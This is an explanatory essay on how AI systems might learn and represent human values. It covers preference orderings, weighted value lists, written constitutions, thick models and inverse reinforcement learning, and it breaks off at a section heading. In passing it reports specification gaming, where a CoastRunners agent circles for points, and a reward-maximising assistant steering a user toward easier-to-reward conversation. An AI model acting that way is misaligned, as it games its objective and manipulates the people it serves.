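# How AI systems can learn and represent the values of users and other stakeholders

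## What does it mean to model values and to model users?

An AI system that acts for people needs some account of what they care about, and two fields of research try to provide one. Values modelling aims to learn and represent the values of the people a system affects. User modelling, which grew out of the study of human–computer interaction, aims to represent the particular person using the system, including what she knows and what she is trying to do. Researchers in both fields often use everyday words such as "goal", "preference" and "value" interchangeably, so these terms need to be defined before the methods make sense.

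### What a request can mean

Suppose a nurse who works nights types the *instruction* "help me get healthier" into an assistant. Her *intention*, what she means by those words, is narrower. She wants to climb the stairs at work without stopping for breath. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, without a reason. She opens the ten-minute workouts and skips the forty-minute ones, and on most days she orders food instead of cooking. A *value* is something a person considers important and uses to judge choices, as distinct from a momentary want. She values independence because she watched her mother lose it. Her *interest* is what is good for her whether or not she wants it, and a doctor might consider her blood pressure more urgent than the stairs. *Norms* are shared rules or expectations about how to behave in a role or setting. People expect anyone who gives health advice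 to refer someone with chest pain to a doctor, and the assistant should do so even if this user would rather not hear it.

An assistant could satisfy one of these and fail the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considered most of them as candidates for what an AI system should follow, and found problems with each. Following instructions literally can produce absurd results. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program that had learned to maximise its score circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but people form foolish and harmful ones, and a fast-acting system will meet situations that nobody formed an intention about. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour can be harmful to them. Gabriel also considered the preferences someone would have if she were rational and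 fully informed, but objected that such a person could still have any goal, including a cruel one. Interests are a better candidate, but stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong.

Gabriel uses "values" in a stronger sense than the everyday one. He says a system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this is too vague to build on, and proposes treating values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. The nurse's independence would count as a value, but her ten-minute workouts would not, since she does them for the sake of something else.

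The two usages differ when people are wrong about what is valuable, because a model may still correctly represent what they hold important. Gabriel accepts that, in practice, any system would have to work from people's beliefs about value, but he denies that learning from their existing choices could make it ethical, because those people could be in error. Values modelling in the sense used here therefore only describes what people care about, and somebody still has to decide what the system should do with that information. Preferences are evidence of what people care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies but are unsuitable as the final target.

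### The user and everyone else

The nurse is the user, but the assistant's advice also affects other people. Her partner eats what she cooks, and if she follows advice to exercise when she would otherwise sleep, she will be more tired when she cares for her patients. A *stakeholder* is anyone a system affects, whether or not they use it, so the nurse, her partner and her patients are all stakeholders. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that research had tended to concentrate on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) still treated it as an open question whether developers should consider only the user or find ways to factor in other people's preferences, goals and well-being.

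User modelling covers fewer people than value modelling, but includes more about each person. A *user model* is a system's stored or implicit representation of one user's traits, beliefs, goals and preferences. It may be a profile with labelled fields, or exist only as patterns inside a language model that has processed the user's messages. Much of this information is unrelated to values. For example, the nurse wrongly believes that a healthy meal takes an hour to make, has never learned to cook, and snacks at three in the morning out of habit.

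These facts change how a system should interpret her behaviour. A system that sees only the takeaway orders might conclude that she values convenience above health. If the cause is the false belief, she needs information that corrects it; if it is the missing skill, she needs a recipe with four ingredients. If she does value convenience that highly, a good assistant would look for healthier takeaways. The orders look the same in all three cases, so a system that models her values without a user model will often misinterpret them. A system with a user model but no account of her values can describe her habits in detail, but it may help her keep them even when they conflict with what she values.

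Existing user models focus heavily on practical matters. *User Modeling in Model-Driven Engineering* (2024) is a systematic review of such models in a branch of software development that builds programs from formal descriptions. Of the 27 papers it covers, nine included the user's knowledge, nine her skills, six her personality, and only three her goals. In that literature, "preferences" means how someone likes an application to behave, such as which language it uses. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of chatbots and similar systems, defines user preferences more broadly as likes, dislikes, interests and priorities, and counts clicks, views and purchases among the evidence for them. Engineers have no common format for recording this information. *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) proposes one, and mentions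 new sources of data for such profiles, such as a smartwatch's estimates of fatigue. The nurse's assistant could use those estimates, but they wouldn't show whether she would give up sleep for fitness.

### Reward functions and policies

Much of the technical work uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical feedback. A *reward function*, R(s, a), assigns a number to how good it is to take action a in situation s. A *policy*, π(s), is a rule that determines which action is taken in situation s. Suppose the health assistant's reward function gives one point for every day the nurse walks for half an hour and subtracts two for every day she sleeps less than six hours. One possible policy is to suggest a walk after breakfast on her days off and to keep quiet after a night shift. The program searches for the policy that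 yields the most reward over time.

Researchers apply the same two terms to people. Anyone can observe part of the nurse's policy, such as her takeaways after work and her ten-minute workouts. On this picture, the policy comes from a reward function that nobody can observe. A system that copied her policy would order the takeaways for her. By learning her reward function instead, researchers hope to find out what she was trying to achieve and help her do it better than she manages alone.

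In reinforcement learning, the "value function" estimates how much reward will follow from a given state of affairs. Despite its name, it has no direct connection with what a person values. A reward function is not a set of values either. It would assign the same points to walking whether the nurse wanted independence or wanted to win a bet with a colleague. The difference between these motives would show only when circumstances changed, for example if she broke an ankle or the colleague moved away.

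### From behaviour to shared values in three steps

When several people have a stake, a system needs more than one person's reward function. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) breaks the task of inferring their values into three steps. (A sociotechnical system is an arrangement of people, institutions and software that work together, such as a hospital.) The framework is a proposal, presented in a conference track for speculative ideas, and the paper includes no experiment to test it. Other researchers have still adopted it because it separates questions that are easy to confuse.

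*Identification* means working out which values matter in a given context. Psychologists have drawn up general lists of human values, but Liscio and colleagues consider these too generic for practical use. They also point out that priorities change with the setting. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may do the reverse during a pandemic. A hospital writing rules for a staff health assistant would probably need to include rest, privacy and fairness between shifts, but could leave out the beauty of nature.

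*Estimation* means working out how each person ranks the values on the list. Researchers usually write the resulting value system as an ordering, such as rest above privacy above fairness. Liscio and colleagues want to base the estimate on both people's actions and the justifications they give, since an action alone often doesn't reveal the values behind it. *Aggregation* then combines the individual orderings into one for the group, or into several if people fall into distinct camps. This takes an ethical choice as well as a calculation, because one option is to find the ordering closest to the majority's, while another is to protect whoever would end up furthest from the result.

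Liscio and colleagues show how the steps can fail with an imaginary citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. The software estimates that her value system differs markedly from the group's. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the software may have misread her contributions, or she may dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the aggregation needs another look. The cause can't be determined from the estimate alone, so they propose having a software agent ask Amber specific questions, such as why she voted for a particular measure. Mistakes in one step also affect the later ones. If nobody puts privacy on the list, for example, it will still be missing when the values are ranked and combined, however carefully that is done.

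Even an accurate ranking of people's values can leave it unclear what to do. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One resident defends it because it brings jobs to the community, and another opposes it because the pollution harms people there. Both appeal to concern for others, and both might rank that value first. To predict their votes, a system would have to know what each resident thinks that value requires in this town. Tzeng and Dignum add that values and behaviour shape each other, so an estimate made once will go out of date. Neither point refutes the framework, but together they suggest that a system needs more than a ranked list of values.

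### How much to learn

The three steps don't specify how much of a person's values a system has to capture. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (Christiano, 2015) describes two ends of a spectrum. In *ambitious value learning*, the system learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and it may choose intermediate steps that she would never have chosen. In *narrow value learning*, it learns her more limited, immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. For the nurse, a narrow system would produce an exercise plan that fits her shifts, while an ambitious one might conclude that she should leave nursing.

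The ambitious goal appeals to people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans. The University of Cambridge's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), a notice for a reading group on posts by the researcher Rohin Shah, calls it the traditional agenda of AI safety: learn all of human values, or write them down, and give them to an AI to maximise. The standard is so high because the AI would maximise whatever it is given. As Gabriel warns, an objective that is almost right can still have a disastrous optimum, because a strong optimiser seeks whatever scores best, even where the learned objective differs from the true one. Another difficulty, according to Christiano, is that people are unsure and inconsistent about the largest questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about what somebody wants. He thought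 it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

Narrow learning looks feasible, and most experimental work is of this kind, but it may not be enough. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Knowing a user's short-term aims, such as keeping an appointment on Tuesday, would then be little help. Christiano answers that some limited aims apply across a wide range of situations. If a system learned that its users want to remain in effective control of it and to understand their own wishes better, it could pursue those aims ingeniously and leave the ultimate questions for people to deliberate on. This depends largely on whether a system can learn a concept as hard to define as "effective control" from ordinary cases and apply it soundly in unfamiliar ones. Christiano acknowledged that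 the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very powerful systems was poorly understood.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Researchers mostly do not state which of these meanings they have in mind, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four influential papers on training AI models with human judgements and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the co-authors read each remaining paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

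The table gives the main results, with two measures of how much the readers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of papers on which they gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
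| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Names no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Seeks to maximise a numerical measure of utility | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Describes values "thinly" | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

In the review's terms, a "thin" description treats values purely as instruments for evaluating and calculating, while a "thick" one sets them in the life of a society. The readers agreed on this question for barely half the papers, and did no better on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the review's percentages for these two questions are weak evidence. The headline figure of 79% is also less reliable than it looks. Two readers who each answered "no definition" for 79% of papers at random would agree about 67% of the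 time, and the actual readers agreed 75% of the time. The finding about preferences is better supported. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the rows of their table average about 70%. They say that some disagreements remained unresolved and that they do not claim to have built an objective survey.

The 82% also depends on the choice of starting papers. All four concern methods that learn from people's judgements of AI outputs, so the papers that cite them were always likely to mention preferences. The figure is good evidence about that influential family of methods but weaker evidence about values research in general. The sample also ends in 2024, so it doesn't capture any change of habit since then.

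Whether the omission is a fault depends partly on what the work aims to do. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper that assumes nobody needs to solve the philosophy of human values before making an AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That is a defensible division of labour for a narrow aim. It is harder to defend developers who present a model as aligned with human values without saying whose judgements went into it, which takes only a sentence. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote in 2022 that it had matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

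## In what form can a machine represent values?

Before a machine can store a value, somebody has to choose a form for it. Researchers use four forms: a ranking of options, often condensed into a number; a weighted list of values; ordinary written text; and structured "thick" models, which also record what a value consists in and why someone holds it. One example can illustrate all four. Daniel, who values honesty, has a friend, Ruth, who is seriously ill. She asks him whether he thinks she is getting better, and he doesn't think so. He can tell her the truth, tell her a comforting lie, or change the subject.

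### A ranking, or a number

A preference ordering lists Daniel's options from best to worst: truth, then changing the subject, then the lie. Decision theorists expect a rational ordering to satisfy certain axioms. *Completeness* means that he either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if he prefers the truth to changing the subject, and changing the subject to the lie, he also prefers the truth to the lie. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory adds two axioms to cover gambles. *Continuity* means that preferences vary smoothly with probabilities. *Independence* means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which one he prefers. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if he were maximising the expected value of a utility function, U.

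Suppose Daniel's utilities are U(lie) = 0, U(truth) = 1 and U(change the subject) = 0.6. The 0.6 means only that he would be indifferent between changing the subject for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of telling the truth and a 40% chance of lying. It doesn't measure how honest changing the subject is. Doubling every number, or adding ten to each, would give a different set of numbers for the same preferences. Economists have long disputed whether utilities can be used to compare different people's well-being.

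Engineers like this form because it is compact. A literal list of comparisons would be enormous and would give no guidance on a new choice, whereas a well-designed function can score options that nobody has listed. The reward functions of reinforcement learning are more restrictive. They score each moment separately and add up the scores:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Suppose Daniel promised Ruth, when she was diagnosed, that he would never lie to her about her illness. Whether a lie today would break a promise depends on that conversation months ago, so a reward based on the present situation can reflect it only if engineers have included the promise in their description of that situation. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that it is flexible enough to explain any behavior. For example, one such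 function gives a score of one to exactly what Daniel did and zero to everything else.

Completeness is the most contested axiom. Daniel may be unable to rank truth against comfort, which is different from being indifferent. If he were indifferent, any small improvement to one option, such as a quieter room in which to tell her, would make him prefer it. If he is still torn after the improvement, he has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a prosperous one with no political freedom. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences. A utility function assigns a number to each option even when a person cannot rank them, so a system that maximises it may steer someone towards one of two lives before she has decided between them.

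Defenders of the axiom argue that gaps in preferences make people exploitable. Suppose Daniel prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B. He might swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used arguments of this kind, known as money pumps, to defend all four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Daniel can protect himself by never accepting an option worse than one he has already turned down, which rules out the second swap. The reply seems to succeed, although it requires Daniel to remember past offers. A system designer may therefore choose to leave gaps in place.

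### Several values with weights

A system can score each option on several values and record how much each value matters to the person, instead of ranking the options directly. The best-known list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to Schwartz (2022), people judge actions by how they might affect the values they cherish, but rarely notice doing so until two of those values conflict. Each person's values have an order of priority, and the trade-off among the relevant ones guides behaviour. *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values that Schwartz says people in all cultures recognise. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) lists them as achievement, power, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, benevolence, universalism, conformity, security and tradition. In his theory, they form a circle with compatible values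 close together and conflicting ones far apart.

Honesty isn't on the list. The nearest value is benevolence, but the wish to spare Ruth pain is benevolent too, so a system that stored only Daniel's ten numbers might not represent his dilemma at all. A list made for this decision could include both honesty and comfort. Suppose he gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and comfort 0.4. Telling the truth scores 1 on honesty and 0.2 on comfort, for a weighted total of 0.68. The lie scores 0 and 0.9, for a total of 0.36. Unlike a single utility number, these scores show that telling the truth means giving up some comfort.

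Adding the scores, however, produces a single number again, which assumes that enough comfort can always make up for a loss of honesty, and vice versa. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages instead. The person *evaluates* each option separately on each value, *commensurates* the results (combines them into a ranking) as far as she can, and then *decides*. In the second stage, she might give honesty absolute priority, or require a minimum of comfort and then favour the most honest option that meets it. She might also leave two options unranked. The model still takes the scores on each value as given, although producing them can itself require reasoning. To judge whether a remark is helpful, for instance, the person has to work out what the listener is trying to achieve.

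*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) focuses on connecting a word such as "honesty" to something a computer can check. It represents a value as a taxonomy, V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is the set of links from general nodes to more specific ones, and I is the importance of each node. Most nodes are labels, but those at the bottom may be *properties*, which are conditions that a program can test. Daniel's taxonomy might divide "honesty" into "says nothing false" and "answers when asked". A program could test the first by checking that he has made no false statements about Ruth's health, and the second by measuring the share of her direct questions that he has answered. A parent's importance must be an average of its children's, so honesty as a whole can't matter more than its most important part. The importances change with the context, and a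 branch with an importance of zero drops out.

One example is uHelp, an app people use to ask their social network for everyday favours. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as giving about as much help as one takes. A community supporting older people rejected this because it wanted older members to feel free to ask for help without offering anything in return. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A model that stored only "fairness: 0.9" for each group would represent the two groups as agreeing.

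To measure how well behaviour fits a taxonomy, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then average the results. In their example, a community satisfies one property, with importance 1, to degree 0.5 and another, with importance 0.5, to degree 0.9. The alignment score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. This score is hard to interpret on its own, because a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75.

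The example also contains a mistake in the property for balanced give and take. As printed, it requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than one, and the score rises with the ratio. A member who asked for ten favours and offered one would therefore count as very fair, which is the opposite of what the single parents wanted. The fraction is probably upside down. In this model, stakeholders agree on the labels but engineers write the properties, so the people whose values the system is supposed to hold could easily miss such a mistake.

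The weights are hard to obtain as well. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several language models rate how strongly texts expressed or opposed each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10, using 10,000 texts for each value. The models often disagreed even about whether a text was for or against the value, with a "sign-flip" rate of 48%. Having the models rank texts against each other cut this to 29%, and raised agreement with existing labels on which of two texts was stronger from 77.4% to 84.2%. Using such profiles of value strength to predict people's answers to opinion surveys raised one model's accuracy on the attribute of religion from 44.5% to 57.4%. But Kim and colleagues fit the scale separately for each value, so a 6 for security and a 6 for benevolence may not be equally strong. A system needs to be able to compare strengths across values in order to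 weigh one value against another.

### What preferences leave out

The first two forms rest on assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call *preferentist*. They divide these assumptions into four theses. Researchers often hold all four, although none strictly requires the others.

| Preferentist thesis | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. | People have limited time and knowledge, can't always compare their values, and build preferences from reasons. | Model those limits, and the values behind the preferences. |
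| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard. | Rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and the theory doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. | Build systems that are consistent within a task, and that can reason about norms. |
| A system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences. | Her preferences change, depend on context and other people, and may be harmful. | Align the system with standards suited to its role. |
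| A system aligned with several people maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences. | Comparing preferences across people needs further moral justification, and majorities can overlook harm to others. | Align the system with standards that those affected negotiate. |

The paper covers so much ground that it argues each point briefly, and its authors say they don't offer a decisive argument for any single thesis. They also accept that a reward function suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

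Daniel's ranking, like the nurse's points for walking, leaves out the reasons behind it. He may tell Ruth the truth because she needs it to plan the time she has left, or because he finds secrets unbearable. Only the first reason gives him grounds to keep quiet if she would rather not know. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) extends the point to public disagreement. One group defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on harmful speech to protect human dignity. The groups could debate those reasons and perhaps revise their views, but a preference model records only two opposite rankings, as though the groups differed in taste.

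In principle, one could include the reasons in the options by listing "tells the truth so that Ruth can plan" and "tells the truth to relieve himself" as separate outcomes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this but object that it would produce impractically many outcomes. Their case against preferences is therefore partly about engineering, which makes it less sweeping than some of their language suggests. The number of outcomes is still a serious problem for anyone who has to build the model.

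What a person values can also depend on context. Daniel might think bluntness is right in a hospital but cruel at a birthday party. A reward function can take the context as a second input, R(s, c), but a system that adds up rewards across many contexts gains by moving into those where reward is easy to earn. An assistant that scored higher for cheerful conversation than for difficult medical questions would have an incentive to steer Ruth towards cheerful conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a system that ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but has no preference between sequences, so it would have no reason to influence which context it was in. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

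### Can better preferences answer the objections?

Economists and philosophers have long known that people's choices can fail to reflect what they care about, and have proposed corrections that keep preferences as the basic unit. Suppose Daniel lies to Ruth when he is exhausted. Some welfare economists would exclude choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, and they might treat exhaustion the same way. Others would use a "laundered" preference, meaning what Daniel would prefer without his errors and biases, for instance if he knew that Ruth had already guessed the truth. A third approach adds preferences about preferences, such as Daniel's wish to be less inclined to lie.

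Edelman and colleagues answer that each correction relies on a judgement that the preference framework can't supply. Somebody has to decide whether exhaustion distorted Daniel's choice or softened a rule he applies too rigidly, and what information he would need to count as fully informed. Even choosing which comparisons to ask about takes some prior idea of what a value is. For example, an interviewer must already know to ask about keeping promises under pressure to find out whether a person has integrity. Edelman and colleagues add that the corrections mostly remove bad data. A system that discards Daniel's lie still has no information about why he tells the truth on other days.

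The point about reasons is the better of the two. Thick models also depend on contestable judgements, such as which aims are part of living well, so a rival approach's dependence on them isn't by itself a reason to prefer thick models. Preferences about preferences also rely on Daniel's own judgement, since he can say which of his choices he disowns. This won't help if he is undecided, or if his higher-order wish itself comes from pressure, perhaps from a family that taught him never to upset the sick. But when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes, that wish gives a system a usable correction without any theory of value.

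### Values as written text

Language models make it possible to express a value in ordinary words, such as "Be honest with people who are seriously ill, but do not cause them needless distress." Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in prose how each company wants its models to behave. The public can read and object to these documents, which is hardly possible with the numbers inside a reward model. The documents can also include reasons and exceptions, and the companies can revise a sentence without collecting new data.

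Developers can put written values in the prompt, where the model processes them along with the user's message, or use them in training. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it using a written principle and revises it, and the developers then train the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices train a reward model. The written value thus becomes partly a numerical score, and the reasons in the text influence the finished system only through the examples they helped to produce.

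Edelman and colleagues call this form "values-as-text" and object that it doesn't specify what a value is or how one value relates to another. In their example, a system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of help to give, so the model has to interpret it anew in each case, with no guarantee of consistency. The rule about sick friends has the same problem, because applying it depends almost entirely on how the model interprets "needless".

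This makes faults hard to trace. If an assistant gives Ruth false reassurance, its developers may not be able to tell whether it misread "honest", "needless" or the relation between them. Adding a third principle can change how the first two work together, so developers can't rely on earlier tests of the pair. A patch such as "but be safe" might lead the assistant to refuse all medical questions. Free text can also include things that aren't values. When researchers ask the public for principles, some people contribute political slogans, which may express a considered position or only loyalty to a side. When a user has worked out a statement of her values in a long conversation with an AI, it can be hard to separate what she believes from suggestions she merely accepted.

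These criticisms apply most clearly to one-line principles, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from a public consultation. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from them because legal systems include precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles. But law is largely text, so a written specification could acquire the same features. OpenAI's Model Spec already includes worked examples, and Anthropic's constitution gives reasons for much of what it asks. The remaining objection is that nobody can verify from a specification alone that a model will apply it consistently. Consistency can be tested, but *Full-Stack Alignment* argues from examples and reports no experiment comparing a written specification with a structured alternative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which language models reasoned poorly about subtle moral questions, but these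 date from 2022 and 2023 and are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

### Thick models of values

Edelman and colleagues instead propose restricting what a system may record as a value, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. A model might accept only values in a certain format, or only those connected to a real practice or moral experience. It might require a value to remain beneficial across many people and situations, which would admit honesty but not a passing fashion. Or it might require an account of when one value improves on another, for example by correcting something the earlier one overlooked.

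The most developed example represents values as *attentional policies*, which describe what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* introduced a way to collect these policies through interviews, store them on "values cards" and link them in a "moral graph". Daniel's honesty might become a short list of things to attend to, namely what Ruth already suspects, decisions she would make differently if she knew, and signs that she wants company more than information. If Ruth asked whether to try an experimental drug, this list would show an AI what to look for, whereas a weight of 0.6 on honesty would be of little use.

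Thick models also offer a way to handle conflicts between values. A weighted list settles a conflict between honesty and tact by giving one of them more weight. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person one is talking to, that explains when each should come first. Respect for Ruth would mean answering her direct questions plainly and not pressing a prognosis on her when she changes the subject.

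This form can also lose some of what people value. The method of attentional policies excludes aims that are merely instrumental, such as acquiring wealth. Yet Edelman and colleagues complain that preference models can't represent someone who values honesty *because* it enables trust. If Daniel gave that reason in an interview, a strict filter might discard his honesty as a means to an end. The structure of attentional policies leaves less room for interpretation, but they are still phrases in ordinary language, so a language model has to decide what counts as a sign that Ruth wants company. Interviewing people also takes more work than recording their clicks or ratings, though those only hint at what people value.

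### Norms and social roles

Attentional policies describe what one person cares about, whereas a norm applies to everyone in a situation, including people who don't share the value behind it. In *contractualist* models, a norm is justified if the people affected could agree to it, or if none of them could reasonably reject it. To look for such norms, a system might simulate a negotiation between those people, or predict what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

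For Daniel and Ruth, such a model might arrive at the rule that friends may keep bad news to themselves but must not lie when asked directly. The sick could accept this rule because they can still find out by asking, and their friends could accept it because it doesn't force them to volunteer a prognosis. If everyone told comforting lies, even true reassurance would lose its value. Edelman and colleagues expect the same reasoning to help with online moderation. A program that bans every slur will ban members of minorities who use one among themselves as a mark of identity, which is hard to justify to them. The main weakness of this approach is that the agreement is imaginary, so its terms depend on how the system represents each party. A model that misunderstands the sick will reach an agreement they would have refused.

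Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. The capabilities they describe, such as assistants that protect a user's values from erosion, are mainly proposals, and they list as an open question whether attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways its users would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin co-wrote both this paper and the earlier critique of preferences, so the paper does not independently confirm that critique.

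*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the goal of alignment should be for a system to follow the norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what that ideal might involve. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows the user's preferences, or that what she wanted in one setting carries over to another. When she must choose between options she can't compare, it helps her understand them without pushing her towards one. It leaves room for her values to develop, and it may refuse to help her harm someone else.

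Some current training already works this way, in their view. When a company asks people which of two answers is more truthful or follows the instructions better, those people are applying a standard for assistants, not necessarily reporting what they would want for themselves. The approach also requires less of a system than inferring everything its users want, because the system only has to learn a limited set of constraints. It still needs to learn each user's preferences to help her, but satisfying them is no longer its only goal.

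The difficulty is that the role of an AI assistant is new. Doctors have professional codes on what to tell a patient, and friends have customs, but no comparable tradition exists for software that millions of people consult on all sorts of subjects. Existing norms can also be oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, so a system can't simply adopt whatever people already do. Suppose Daniel asks an assistant to write Ruth a cheerful message telling her how much better she looks. A system that matched his preferences would write it, but reasonable people disagree about whether a good assistant should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the standard should be.

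## How can a system infer what people want from what they do?

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of people's values to collect, since people produce it all day without anyone having to question them. The main method for learning from it is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

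### How the method works

Suppose a navigation company wants to know what drivers care about on their way to work. Its engineers begin with a *decision process without a reward*, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and where each action leads. On a road network, a situation is the stretch of road a driver is on, and an action is a turn onto another. The engineers then collect recorded journeys. They also need a *model of choice*, a rule that links rewards to behaviour, because they can't tell from a journey alone whether someone took the hilly road for the view or missed her turning. Finally, a program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded journeys most probable under that rule.

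The usual model of choice is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here P(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every available action a′. Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best one.

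Take a commuter, Leila, who has two routes to work and drives route A on 80% of days and route B on 20%. Each route is a single choice with nothing to follow, so Q is simply the reward, R. Dividing one probability by the other gives:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β (R_A − R_B)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

so β (R_A − R_B) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, route A is worth 1.39 more to her than route B. If β is 2, it is worth only 0.69 more. Her behaviour fixes the product of the two numbers and nothing else, so a careful driver with a mild preference looks exactly like a careless driver with a strong one.

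This does little harm if the company only wants to predict how often Leila will take route A, but it matters if a city is deciding whether to close route A and wants to know how much she would lose. Researchers often set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of measurement. That becomes risky when they compare two people, because one may be more careless than the other. Later proofs show that the ambiguity extends well beyond the scale.

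To fit the reward, a program might start by giving both routes the same value, which predicts an even split. Leila takes route A 80% of the time, so the program raises that route's value and predicts again, until the two values differ by 1.39. For a whole city, engineers usually describe each road by features such as minutes and hills, and give each feature a weight. Suppose the current weights predict an average of 20 minutes and three hills per journey, but real journeys average 23 minutes and one hill. The program then makes hills count for more relative to time, and it stops adjusting the weights when the predicted averages match the real ones. Each change in the weights can alter the best route from anywhere in the city, so the program has to plan all the journeys again. This repeated planning accounts for most of the computation in IRL.

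### From perfect experts to noisy ones

The control theorist Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000. They assumed that the person being observed was an expert acting optimally. Many reward functions fit any such behaviour, so they chose one under which the expert's policy scored clearly higher than the alternatives. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed that a program can imitate an expert by matching the totals of the relevant features, such as minutes and hills, without identifying the expert's reward function.

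This approach is awkward to apply to real people because a margin method needs one route to be the clear winner, and there isn't one if Leila takes route B one day in five. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's 2007 Bayesian version used the noisy-rationality formula instead. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function and raises the probability of those that make the observed choices likely. The resulting probabilities give a measure of how uncertain the system should be about which reward function is right.

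In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived almost the same formula in a different way. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the averages seen in the data, and Ziebart's team proposed choosing the most random one, since any other choice would assume something the data don't support. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, so the method became known as *maximum-entropy IRL*. They tested it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Later versions replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks.

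### The same formula in economics

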